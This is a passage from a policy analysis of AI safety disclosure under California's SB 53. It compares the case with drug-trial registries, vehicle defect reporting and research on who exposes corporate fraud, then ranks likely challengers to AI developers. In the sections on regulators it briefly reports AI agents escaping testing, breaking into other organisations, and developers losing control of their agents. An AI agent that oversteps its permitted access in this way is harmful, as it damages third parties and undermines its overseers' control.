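GSK said it "strongly disagrees" with the analysis and called it incomplete and methodologically limited, according to MDedge. Nissen and Wolski had already conceded many of the limitations. Most of the trials were small and short, and they were not designed to study heart attacks. Few had specialists confirm the reported heart attacks, and reclassifying a handful of events could have changed the result. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that when other researchers applied different, "arguably more appropriate" statistical corrections to the same data, the increase was no longer significant.

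RECORD, a GSK trial of 4,447 patients, tested whether rosiglitazone caused more cardiovascular harm than standard diabetes drugs. Its final results, published in 2009, showed no overall increase in cardiovascular hospitalisations and deaths. Nissen argued that RECORD had missed many heart attacks, because its heart attack rate was less than a third of the rate in a similar trial of another diabetes drug. GSK acknowledged that 40% of the patients were no longer taking rosiglitazone by the end, which would tend to make a harmful drug look safer than it is.

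The FDA asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine the RECORD trial's records, and Duke confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA lifted its main restrictions on rosiglitazone (Avandia). Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said its "level of concern is considerably reduced", according to NEJM's *FDA Removes Restrictions on Avandia* (2013). Nissen replied that one reanalysis could not exonerate the drug. He had also objected that Duke could judge only the files GSK gave it while GSK faced lawsuits (NEJM, 2013). Two years later, the FDA removed the last of its special controls (FDA, 2015).

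GSK later gave outside researchers access to individual patients' records, which Nissen and Wolski had lacked. Wallach and colleagues used these records to reanalyse 33 trials. The table compares their estimate for heart attacks with the earlier ones. A ratio above 1 means more heart attacks on rosiglitazone.

| Source of the estimate | Evidence | Ratio for heart attacks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
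| Nissen and Wolski | Summaries of 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| *Rosiglitazone*, a reanalysis | The same trials plus interim RECORD results | 1.35 (1.04–1.75) |
| RECORD, as given in *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* | One trial, final results | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| Wallach and colleagues | Patient records from 33 trials | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |

These estimates differ less than the dispute over them suggests. All are above 1, and RECORD's interval includes both no effect and the 43% increase it supposedly disproved. Wallach and colleagues found stronger evidence of heart failure, with an odds ratio of 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09), but regulators had warned about that before 2007. It remains uncertain whether rosiglitazone causes heart attacks.

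The patient records also exposed a weakness in the register. In 26 of the 29 trials that Wallach and colleagues could compare, the records contained more heart attacks than GSK's summaries did. Nissen and Wolski had written in 2007 that GSK's public summaries were "not sufficient to enable a robust assessment" of the risk. The summaries were enough to raise a serious alarm but not to settle whether it was justified, and in the meantime a profitable drug lost most of its market. SB 53 also requires only summaries, so a challenge to an AI developer based on them could easily end in a similar dispute.

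### The duty to report trial results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made disclosure a general duty by requiring sponsors to submit the results of many trials to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public federal database, normally within a year of collecting the data for the main outcome. The rule detailing this duty took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it came due a year later.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to have reported results. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and at any time for 2,686 (64%). They had submitted none for the remaining 1,523. Compliance was not improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought the likely reason was that regulators were not enforcing the law.

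Even when sponsors report results, these may not match what they publish elsewhere. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the ClinicalTrials.gov entry and the publication in 74% of the large late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial. Readers can find them only because the sponsor reported the same trial in two places. Critics of OpenAI made a similar comparison between its system cards and its frameworks.

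### Public trackers

DeVito and colleagues turned their audit into a website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* It lists each overdue trial with its sponsor and the number of days it is late, and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. Its makers say they built it because the FDA is "not publicly tracking compliance". The site was still being updated in November 2026.

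The tracker works because a sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, long before the results are known. This gives outsiders a list of the results to expect, and they can use a computer to find the missing ones without medical expertise.

The tracker has made late sponsors much easier to identify, but its effect on their behaviour is less clear. In 2026 the FDA found that 29.6% of the studies it considered highly likely to fall under the law had no results, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The 2020 audit found 36%, but the FDA counted a different set of trials, and sponsors of the older ones had had more years to report, so the improvement can't be credited to the tracker.

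*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 overdue trials at British universities had no results in the database in October 2020. American law, as the tracker then applied it, covered only four of them. Critics can use a tracker to shame the sponsors of the others for ignoring good practice, but not to report them to a regulator for breaking the law.

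### Seife v. HHS and the FDA's enforcement record

Private individuals can't sue a sponsor for failing to report results. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, instead sued the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA and the database. HHS had exempted many trials that ended before its rule took effect in January 2017 and whose products the FDA approved only later. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the 2007 Act required sponsors to report results from those trials too.

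The ruling, won by two plaintiffs, extended the duty to report to up to ten years of older trials, but it did not make the government penalise anyone. *Seife* suggests that outsiders without a right to sue companies may still be able to sue an agency that reads a disclosure law too narrowly. Forcing California's attorney general to bring a case under SB 53 would be much harder, because courts generally let prosecutors decide which cases to pursue.

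The FDA usually first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct the problem. It had sent 232 of these since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, a post on the agency's 2026 campaign. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* describes a 2021 notice to the drug company Acceleron about a trial that began in 2012.

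The available penalties are more serious than this record implies. The FDA can seek up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and the government can withhold research grants, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. A sponsor that ignores a formal notice for 30 days also risks a daily fine of up to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig. The $10,000 penalty would be trivial for a large company, but the daily fine could reach about $5.5 million in a year.

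On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily with reporting rules for more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. Two letters are few compared with 3,000 trials, though some sponsors may have reported results after the reminders. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, had called the FDA's earlier enforcement "sporadic".

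### Early warning reports on vehicles

American carmakers send much of their defect data to a regulator instead of publishing it, an arrangement closer to SB 53's confidential filings. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after many people died in Ford Explorers whose Firestone tyres had failed. The act requires manufacturers to send regular early warning reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls. The reports cover deaths, injuries, property damage, warranty claims, customer complaints and field reports, in which dealers or engineers describe faults they have seen.

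NHTSA publishes figures on deaths, injuries and property damage. It generally keeps manufacturers' data on warranty claims, complaints and field reports confidential because competitors could use the data. These confidential records often contain the earliest signs of a defect, since customers usually complain about a car stalling before a stall causes a death. Motorists can also complain directly to NHTSA, which publishes their complaints in a database.

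The system depends on NHTSA noticing patterns that outsiders can't see, and it failed over General Motors' ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and potentially disabling the airbags. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and recalled 8.7 million in the United States over the defect, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). The defect caused at least 124 deaths. NHTSA had information linking the switch to fatal crashes as early as 2007, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. In testimony to the Senate, the Inspector General's office dated the first early warning data and complaints about the switch to more than ten years earlier.

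The inspector general found problems at every stage between receiving a report and opening an investigation:

- **Classification.** Manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 broad categories with little guidance. Similar problems ended up in different categories, sometimes within one company, according to the National Law Review.
- **Usefulness.** NHTSA's own investigative chiefs considered the resulting data to be of little use.
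- **Statistics.** The defects office did not follow standard statistical practices when it analysed the reports, so it had no sound way to separate a real pattern from chance.
- **Screening.** Staff set aside 90% of consumer complaints, according to Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*, a watchdog group's summary.
- **Staffing.** The office had eight people to screen for defects, four to analyse early warning data and 16 to investigate, according to Automotive Fleet. NHTSA agreed to all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations.

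In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury, along with certain warranty claims, over 11 years. Neither the public nor NHTSA could have found a pattern in the unfiled reports.

An outsider with access to discovery did more to expose the GM defect. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart ignition switches from older and newer cars and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. In 2013 the lawyer deposed the GM engineer responsible for the switch, and the recall followed within a year. The Meltons had a claim because their daughter had died, so they gained access to discovery only after the harm had happened.

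### Crash reports for automated driving

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. The order covered crashes in which the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash and someone died, someone went to hospital or a pedestrian was hit, among other criteria listed by Mondaq. NHTSA publishes the data and updates them monthly.

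Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported renewing the order in 2026 but objected to these redactions, because the written account can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. Although readers can count crashes without these fields, they can rarely tell what the software did wrong or whether an update fixed it.

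The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended the reporting deadline from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025), and companies no longer had to report a crash that another company had already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). NHTSA later estimated that annual paperwork would fall from 31,319 hours to 19,208, a cut of almost 40% (PolicyRisk, *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*). The public loses little information when duplicate reports are dropped, but the longer deadline matters more to an investigator who wants to examine a car before anyone repairs it.

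In 2023 the *Washington Post* used NHTSA crash data to count 736 crashes in the United States involving Tesla's driver-assistance software since 2019, 17 of them fatal. The newspaper later sued NHTSA for the fields redacted from the data. In 2025 Tesla asked the judge to reject the request, arguing that disclosure would benefit competitors.

Researchers have had more trouble, because a count of crashes says little about risk without the distance driven:

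crash rate = crashes / miles driven

If one company reports 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 20 in 2 million, the first has five times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. The crash-reporting order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, and its researchers have combined it with the crash reports to argue that its cars crash less often than human drivers. That is a legitimate use of the data, but outsiders can't run the same check on a company that keeps its mileage private.

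Plaintiffs in crash cases can often get better evidence from the car's own logs once they reach discovery, so they use the reports mainly to show that the company knew about similar crashes. Regulators have used the duty to report more directly, by penalizing a company for leaving out facts. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and then admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Officials could compare the report with video of the crash, but members of the public who read it had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

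### What outsiders need, and what AI disclosure gives them

The rosiglitazone challenge depended above all on a complete register. Nissen and Wolski could not have done their analysis from journals alone, because 26 of the trials they used had never been published in one. SB 53 should give outsiders a nearly complete list of the frontier models developers release, but not of the evaluations they run on them. Nobody has to register an AI evaluation in advance, so outsiders can't list missing results as the trials tracker does. Requiring developers to register each catastrophic-risk test before running it would be a modest addition to SB 53 and would make selective reporting much easier to detect.

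AI evaluations also lack comparable formats. Nissen and Wolski could combine 42 trials because a heart attack counts as roughly the same event in each. AI developers use different tests, prompts and scoring, as the two versions of the virology test showed. A common form may not solve this, since companies filled in NHTSA's 24 categories inconsistently. A shared test would need precise instructions and someone to check that developers followed them.

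AI disclosure comes closest to meeting the need for expert readers. Universities, nonprofit groups and government institutes employ people who can interpret a system card. But those readers have much less time than Nissen and Wolski did. Rosiglitazone had been on sale, unchanged, for about eight years when they published. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so an analysis that took a year would probably describe a model that most customers had stopped using. The analysis might still matter if the developer's next model had the same weakness.

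Of these conditions, whether regulators will act is the hardest to judge. The FDA acted within weeks once the rosiglitazone analysis was public, but for years it did little about thousands of missing trial results. California has shown that it will sue an AI developer after a serious incident, though apparently not yet under SB 53. Its attorney general would have to persuade a court to restrict a product, whereas the FDA can do so itself on the evidence of a published analysis. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act, so a challenger with good evidence of danger may have more success taking it to the Commission.

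## Who the likely challengers are

The rosiglitazone challenge needed two researchers who could combine 42 trials and a regulator willing to act on what they found. AI safety claims have many more potential challengers, with different skills, budgets and motives. Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of which are likely to succeed.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied investors' class actions from 1996 to 2004 against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, because those were more likely to be frivolous. This left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas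 edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press had called Sherron Watkins, an employee, the whistleblower.

In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's managers or board exposed the problem.

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
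| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% |
| Others | About 5% |

When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" explains who exposes fraud mainly by access to information and by reward. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a lawyer or short seller has to look for it. Potential detectors without direct access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud, and those with a financial incentive were 23 points more likely. Health care provides the best test of rewards because the government pays for much of American health care, and the federal False Claims Act lets people who reveal fraud against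 the government collect 15–30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The reward didn't seem to encourage weak cases, since the share of frivolous suits was lower in health care.

The study covers only frauds that came to light, and the figure for short sellers is partly inferred from unusual trading before the news broke. In later work, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected. They based this on former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which came under unusually close scrutiny after the firm collapsed in 2002. The table therefore shows who exposed the known frauds, and we can't assume that the same people would find the rest.

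### Employees

Employees of AI developers know which tests their company ran and which results it left out. Many would like to see dangers fixed but have good reason to fear for their careers. In the fraud study, 82% of the employees who gave their names said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers stayed anonymous.

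Congress protected corporate whistleblowers from retaliation in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this brought more of them forward. SB 53 similarly protects employees without paying them. The SEC has offered whistleblowers rewards since 2010, usually 10–30% of what it collects in cases that bring in more than $1 million. An employee who could show that a developer misled its investors might therefore have a stronger incentive to come forward under securities law than under SB 53.

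But employees who own shares in the company have a financial reason not to challenge it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicts that the company's stock-market listing will create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely. An employee who exposed a serious safety problem during that time could wipe out much of her wealth.

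A published evaluation gives a challenger a specific claim to contradict. If the developer reports in the system card that a safeguard worked, the challenger needs only the entry in the test log where it failed.

### Watchdog groups and larger advocacy organisations

A small watchdog group wants developers to keep their promises. It needs few resources to compare their documents, as the Midas Project did, but it can usually only complain to officials or go to the press. It also depends on attention and donations, which gives it a reason to present an ambiguous breach as a clear one.

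Larger advocacy organisations have lawyers, members and lobbyists, so they can hire experts and pay for a long case. Environmental groups used the same resources to win citizen suits, but they also had a statute that let them sue. Under SB 53, a large organisation may get more from a legislature than from a judge. It could collect a year of vague transparency reports and use them to argue for a stricter law. Its choice of cases will depend on its wider campaign. The nonprofits now suing five developers, for example, want to freeze new models altogether.

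### Journalists

Few reporters can judge a biology evaluation, but reporters can draw attention to a discrepancy and persuade insiders to talk. They also seem to benefit professionally from exposing fraud, unlike most other whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 in similar jobs. Within a year, 18% of those who had exposed frauds had been promoted and none demoted, compared with 10% promoted and 12% demoted in the other group. The sample is small, but it suggests that reporters have a career incentive to pursue such stories.

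Prominent outlets matter most. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed 10 of the 11 frauds revealed by daily news outlets. These papers may have better sources, and they can more easily withstand pressure from a company. When *Fortune* was preparing a critical article about Enron, three executives flew to New York to try to convince its editors that the reporter was wrong. A watchdog group with a strong case against an AI developer may have little effect if no major outlet reports it.

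Journalists will tend to choose stories that readers can follow, such as a developer missing a numerical target it had promised to meet, over stories about a flawed confidence interval, even if the flaw hides a greater danger.

### Academics and independent evaluators

Academics and evaluators, unlike most other challengers, can judge whether a test measures the danger it is meant to measure. They can use the technical detail in a system card to criticise the method or rerun the test. Academics want publishable findings, and they often work too slowly to affect a model's release. Evaluators such as METR work faster, but they need the developer's permission to test anything that isn't publicly available.

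Auditors are a discouraging precedent for AI evaluators. In Dyck and colleagues' study, half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those whose client somebody else exposed. The auditors who exposed a fraud didn't gain significantly more new clients either. An AI evaluator that publishes a damaging finding could similarly lose access to the developer's next model.

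Auditors may detect more fraud if they are given more responsibility for finding it. Their share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 auditing standard made them more responsible for looking for fraud, although the Enron scandal had also frightened auditors by then. Illinois's audits of AI developers would be more useful to other challengers if the auditors had to look for misleading evaluations as well as missing paperwork.

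### State attorneys general

A state attorney general has the money to hire experts and the power to compel documents, and the office's staff can use a published evaluation to decide which records to demand.

Most attorneys general are elected, so they have good reason to choose cases that voters understand. Cases about chatbots that harm children or agents that hack businesses are easier to understand than a case about a questionable score on a bioweapons evaluation. The state suits against OpenAI fit this pattern. A watchdog group that wants an attorney general to act on a technical breach will probably need to connect it to a harm that people already care about.

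### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the investigation's subject as unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. Two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

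The FTC's demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source, that they also cover some marketing materials and that the agency plans to question top executives. With these records, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The system cards would then help show what each company was willing to admit, and when.

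The FTC has the power to bring a strong deception case, but outsiders can't count on it to do so. It has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It works under a president who called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" in the month it confirmed the inquiry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force that Engadget considers more interested in American industrial leadership than in regulation.

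### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office depends less than other challengers on what developers publish, because signatories to the Code of Practice send it their full model reports. Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to examine their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

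On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

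In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings by the end of the year or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the companies contest that and win, the office would lose much of its authority over models during the period when developers first learn what they can do.

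The office also has a motive to show that the law works. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has suggested that companies' warnings about extinction may be partly marketing. But she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Developers that publish frank evaluations will probably hear that argument often.

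### Injury lawyers

American injury lawyers usually take a share of the damages, often about a third, and pay the costs of the case themselves. Suppose a lawyer has a 30% chance of winning $9 million for the family of someone a chatbot harmed. Her expected fee is 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000, so the case is worth taking if it costs her $500,000. If a model could help start an epidemic but has hurt nobody, there are no damages for a lawyer to share, so she would earn no fee.

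These lawyers therefore choose cases by likely damages rather than the severity of the risk. They have money and courtroom experience, but they will mostly use evaluations of self-harm, dangerous advice and similar problems, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

Lawyers also tend to get involved after someone else has found the problem. Dyck and colleagues note that class-action firms had automated their work so much that they sued whenever a share price fell sharply, yet they exposed only 3% of the frauds in the study. In AI, too, lawyers will probably add pressure after a problem is exposed more often than they expose one themselves.

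### Investors and short sellers

Until 2026 few investors could trade shares in a company that mainly develops frontier AI, though they could buy Alphabet, Google's parent, or Meta. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration statement to the SEC. It made a version public in October, and its shares, sold at $83 each in the offering, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI has not listed its shares but could do so as early as 2027, according to The Paypers.

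Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The page counts tell us little by themselves, because much of the material concerns ordinary business risks and companies going public commonly list everything they can think of. But Anthropic's warnings about safety are unusually direct:

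- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse it or let it act with too much autonomy.
- Models may develop faster than Anthropic can evaluate them and build safeguards.
- Anthropic makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will identify every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
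- People may get around its safeguards, or the company may disable them by accident.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down the danger. He objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. A prospectus can be alarming by Wall Street's standards but mild by those of people who follow AI safety closely.

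These broad warnings make it harder for shareholders to argue that Anthropic hid the general danger, but they protect the company less when shareholders challenge a specific claim about a test or safeguard. Investors can now compare the prospectus with each system card, though those who bought on the open market may struggle to trace their shares to the offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so their shares may be mixed with the ones the company sold.

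Shareholders can't easily change Anthropic's conduct by voting. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Many shareholders may not want more caution, because they gain if a risky model sells well and outsiders bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

Short sellers are more promising challengers because they profit from bad news and can afford to test a developer's claims. A fund that bets $100 million against a stock makes $2 million before costs if the price falls by 2%. But Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 2% fall would erase $26 billion. One misleading evaluation would cause such a fall only if investors expected it to stop sales or bring enormous liability. It would matter even less at SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.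 Short sellers also gain from exaggerated fears, so others should check their evidence carefully.

### Insurers and business customers

An insurer can ask a developer for private test results before offering cover, to estimate how much it may have to pay out. If the results are poor, it can raise the price or exclude a risk. This gives it real influence over ordinary losses, but not the largest ones. Anthropic told investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

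The insurers of potential victims may have more use for public evaluations. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital's insurer pays for the damage. The insurer can usually take the hospital's place and sue whoever was responsible, and it has the money to do so. The developer's published hacking scores could help it prove negligence.

Large business customers have leverage too. Anthropic said in its S-1 that it expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future. One of them could demand extra tests in its contract. But businesses mostly care whether a product is reliable and keeps their data safe. A dissatisfied customer will usually change suppliers quietly, which puts pressure on the developer but doesn't reveal the problem to anyone else.

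### Rival developers

A competing developer is the outsider best equipped to test a developer's claims, because it has the staff, the computing power and its own versions of many of the same tests. Federal law also lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising that costs it sales, so a rival may have a remedy that a watchdog group lacks.

A rival's motive is commercial. It gains most by attacking the safety claims that win customers, which may have little to do with the greatest dangers. It may also demand rules that it already meets and that a smaller competitor can't afford. Its complaint can still be correct, and publishing the full method would let others check it.

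Several things discourage open attacks:

- **Shared reputation.** Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation.
- **Retaliation in kind.** A developer that criticises a competitor's evaluations invites the same scrutiny of its own.
- **Business ties.** Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Google, another rival, holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price.

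Rivals may therefore prefer to pass information to journalists or officials, where it can still do damage without starting a public fight.

### How challengers depend on one another

Few of these groups can complete a challenge alone. An employee or watchdog finds a discrepancy, a journalist publicises it, and an attorney general compels the documents that show what happened. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, for instance, cited a Reuters story that relied on unnamed sources. In a 2010 summary of their work on fraud, Dyck and colleagues similarly found that the United States relies on "a complex web of market actors that complement each other", which other countries can't reproduce by copying one institution.

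A chain like this is only as good as its weakest step. Suppose a watchdog has a 50% chance of finding a real discrepancy, the press has a 40% chance of bringing it to officials' attention, and officials then have a 10% chance of demanding documents. These figures are invented. The chance that all three happen is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%

If better disclosure made the watchdog certain to find the discrepancy, the total would rise only to 4%. If instead officials acted half the time, it would rise to 10%. But clear evidence can improve all three chances, because a breach stated in numbers is also easier to report and prosecute. Doubling each chance would raise the total to 16% (1 × 0.8 × 0.2). This is a strong reason to require specific disclosures, even when enforcement is weak.

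Officials also pass information back to everyone else. California's lawsuit, for example, made public how often OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents, and any later plaintiff can start from that figure.

Each group can also distort what it passes on. A reporter may turn the watchdog's careful reading into a headline about lawbreaking, and the attorney general may then pursue the part that appeals to voters. The disclosed documents are valuable because anyone later in the chain can read them directly.

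### Whether disclosure mainly helps the well resourced

Disclosure lowers the cost of a challenge for everyone, but the saving matters most to groups with little money. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out through interviews whether a developer kept a promise. An attorney general could afford that, but a watchdog group with $300,000 a year could investigate only one developer annually. If published documents cut the cost to $10,000, the group could check every major developer.

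When the challenge is technical, disclosure instead helps challengers with more money. If a detailed system card cuts the cost of rerunning a biology evaluation from $1 million to $600,000, the watchdog still can't afford it, but a rival, a hedge fund or a government can, and saves $400,000. These amounts are again invented, but testing a model does cost more than reading a document.

The fraud study offers some support for the view that disclosure helps with smaller cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted cases by their fines and settlements, people without direct access to information were no longer at a disadvantage. They concluded that the cost of gathering information mainly deters challenges in smaller cases, since a huge fraud is worth investigating whatever the cost. Catastrophic AI risk has enormous stakes, as a huge fraud does, but before a disaster no private challenger can expect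 much money for exposing the danger. Cheap public information may therefore matter more for AI than it did for the largest frauds.

A small, poorly funded group can often start a challenge, but it usually needs a much richer or more powerful group to finish it. SB 53 does little to help small groups get further on their own, because only officials can see the confidential filings and seek penalties.

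The ranking below is a judgment about which groups are most likely to use disclosed evaluations, including those disclosed only to regulators. It is based on each group's motive, skills, access and ability to act on the result, not on its overall power over developers.

| Rank | Group | Most likely use of disclosed evaluations | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small watchdog groups | Comparing system cards with safety frameworks | They read everything and need little money, but can't compel an answer |
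| 2 | EU AI Office | Checking full model reports and demanding more information | It has access, experts and penalties, though its first cases concern incidents |
| 3 | Academics and independent evaluators | Criticising or rerunning tests | They have the best skills for it, but lack time and secure access |
| 4 | Journalists | Publicising contradictions that others find | They benefit from exposing them, but few can assess the science |
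| 5 | State attorneys general | Proving what a developer knew or misstated | They have the strongest American powers, but usually act after visible harm |
| 6 | Larger advocacy organisations | Supporting lawsuits and campaigns for new laws | They can pay for experts, but SB 53 gives them no right to sue |
| 7 | Employees | Showing that a published result is false or incomplete | They have the best evidence and the most to lose |
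| 8 | Injury lawyers | Showing that a developer knew of a danger | They need an injured client, and most injuries fall outside SB 53 |
| 9 | FTC | Comparing safety claims with internal records | It can demand better evidence than the public cards, and its willingness to sue is uncertain |
| 10 | Investors and short sellers | Looking for misleading statements that affect the share price | They have money, but most evaluations won't move the price |
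| 11 | Business customers | Choosing suppliers and negotiating contracts | They can ask for private results and rarely complain in public |
| 12 | Insurers | Setting prices and recovering money after a claim | They prefer private data and avoid the largest risks |
| 13 | Rival developers | Attacking a competitor's claims, often through others | They have excellent skills, but fear scrutiny and have business ties |

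## How developers respond to disclosure duties

A developer that expects watchdog groups and attorneys general to study its disclosures has reasons to change what it tests, what it promises and how it words them. It can also attack the disclosure law or the people who use that law. Some responses don't make outside challenge harder. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules.

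### Testing less

A company that must publish every safety test result may decide not to test. As a made-up example, suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of a bad result. A good result brings in $5 million, while a bad result that the company has to disclose costs it $25 million. Suppose also that customers take silence to mean that the company hasn't run the test, so silence costs nothing.

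If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes a good result and hides a bad one. Its expected gain from testing is:

0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3

If disclosure is mandatory, it is:

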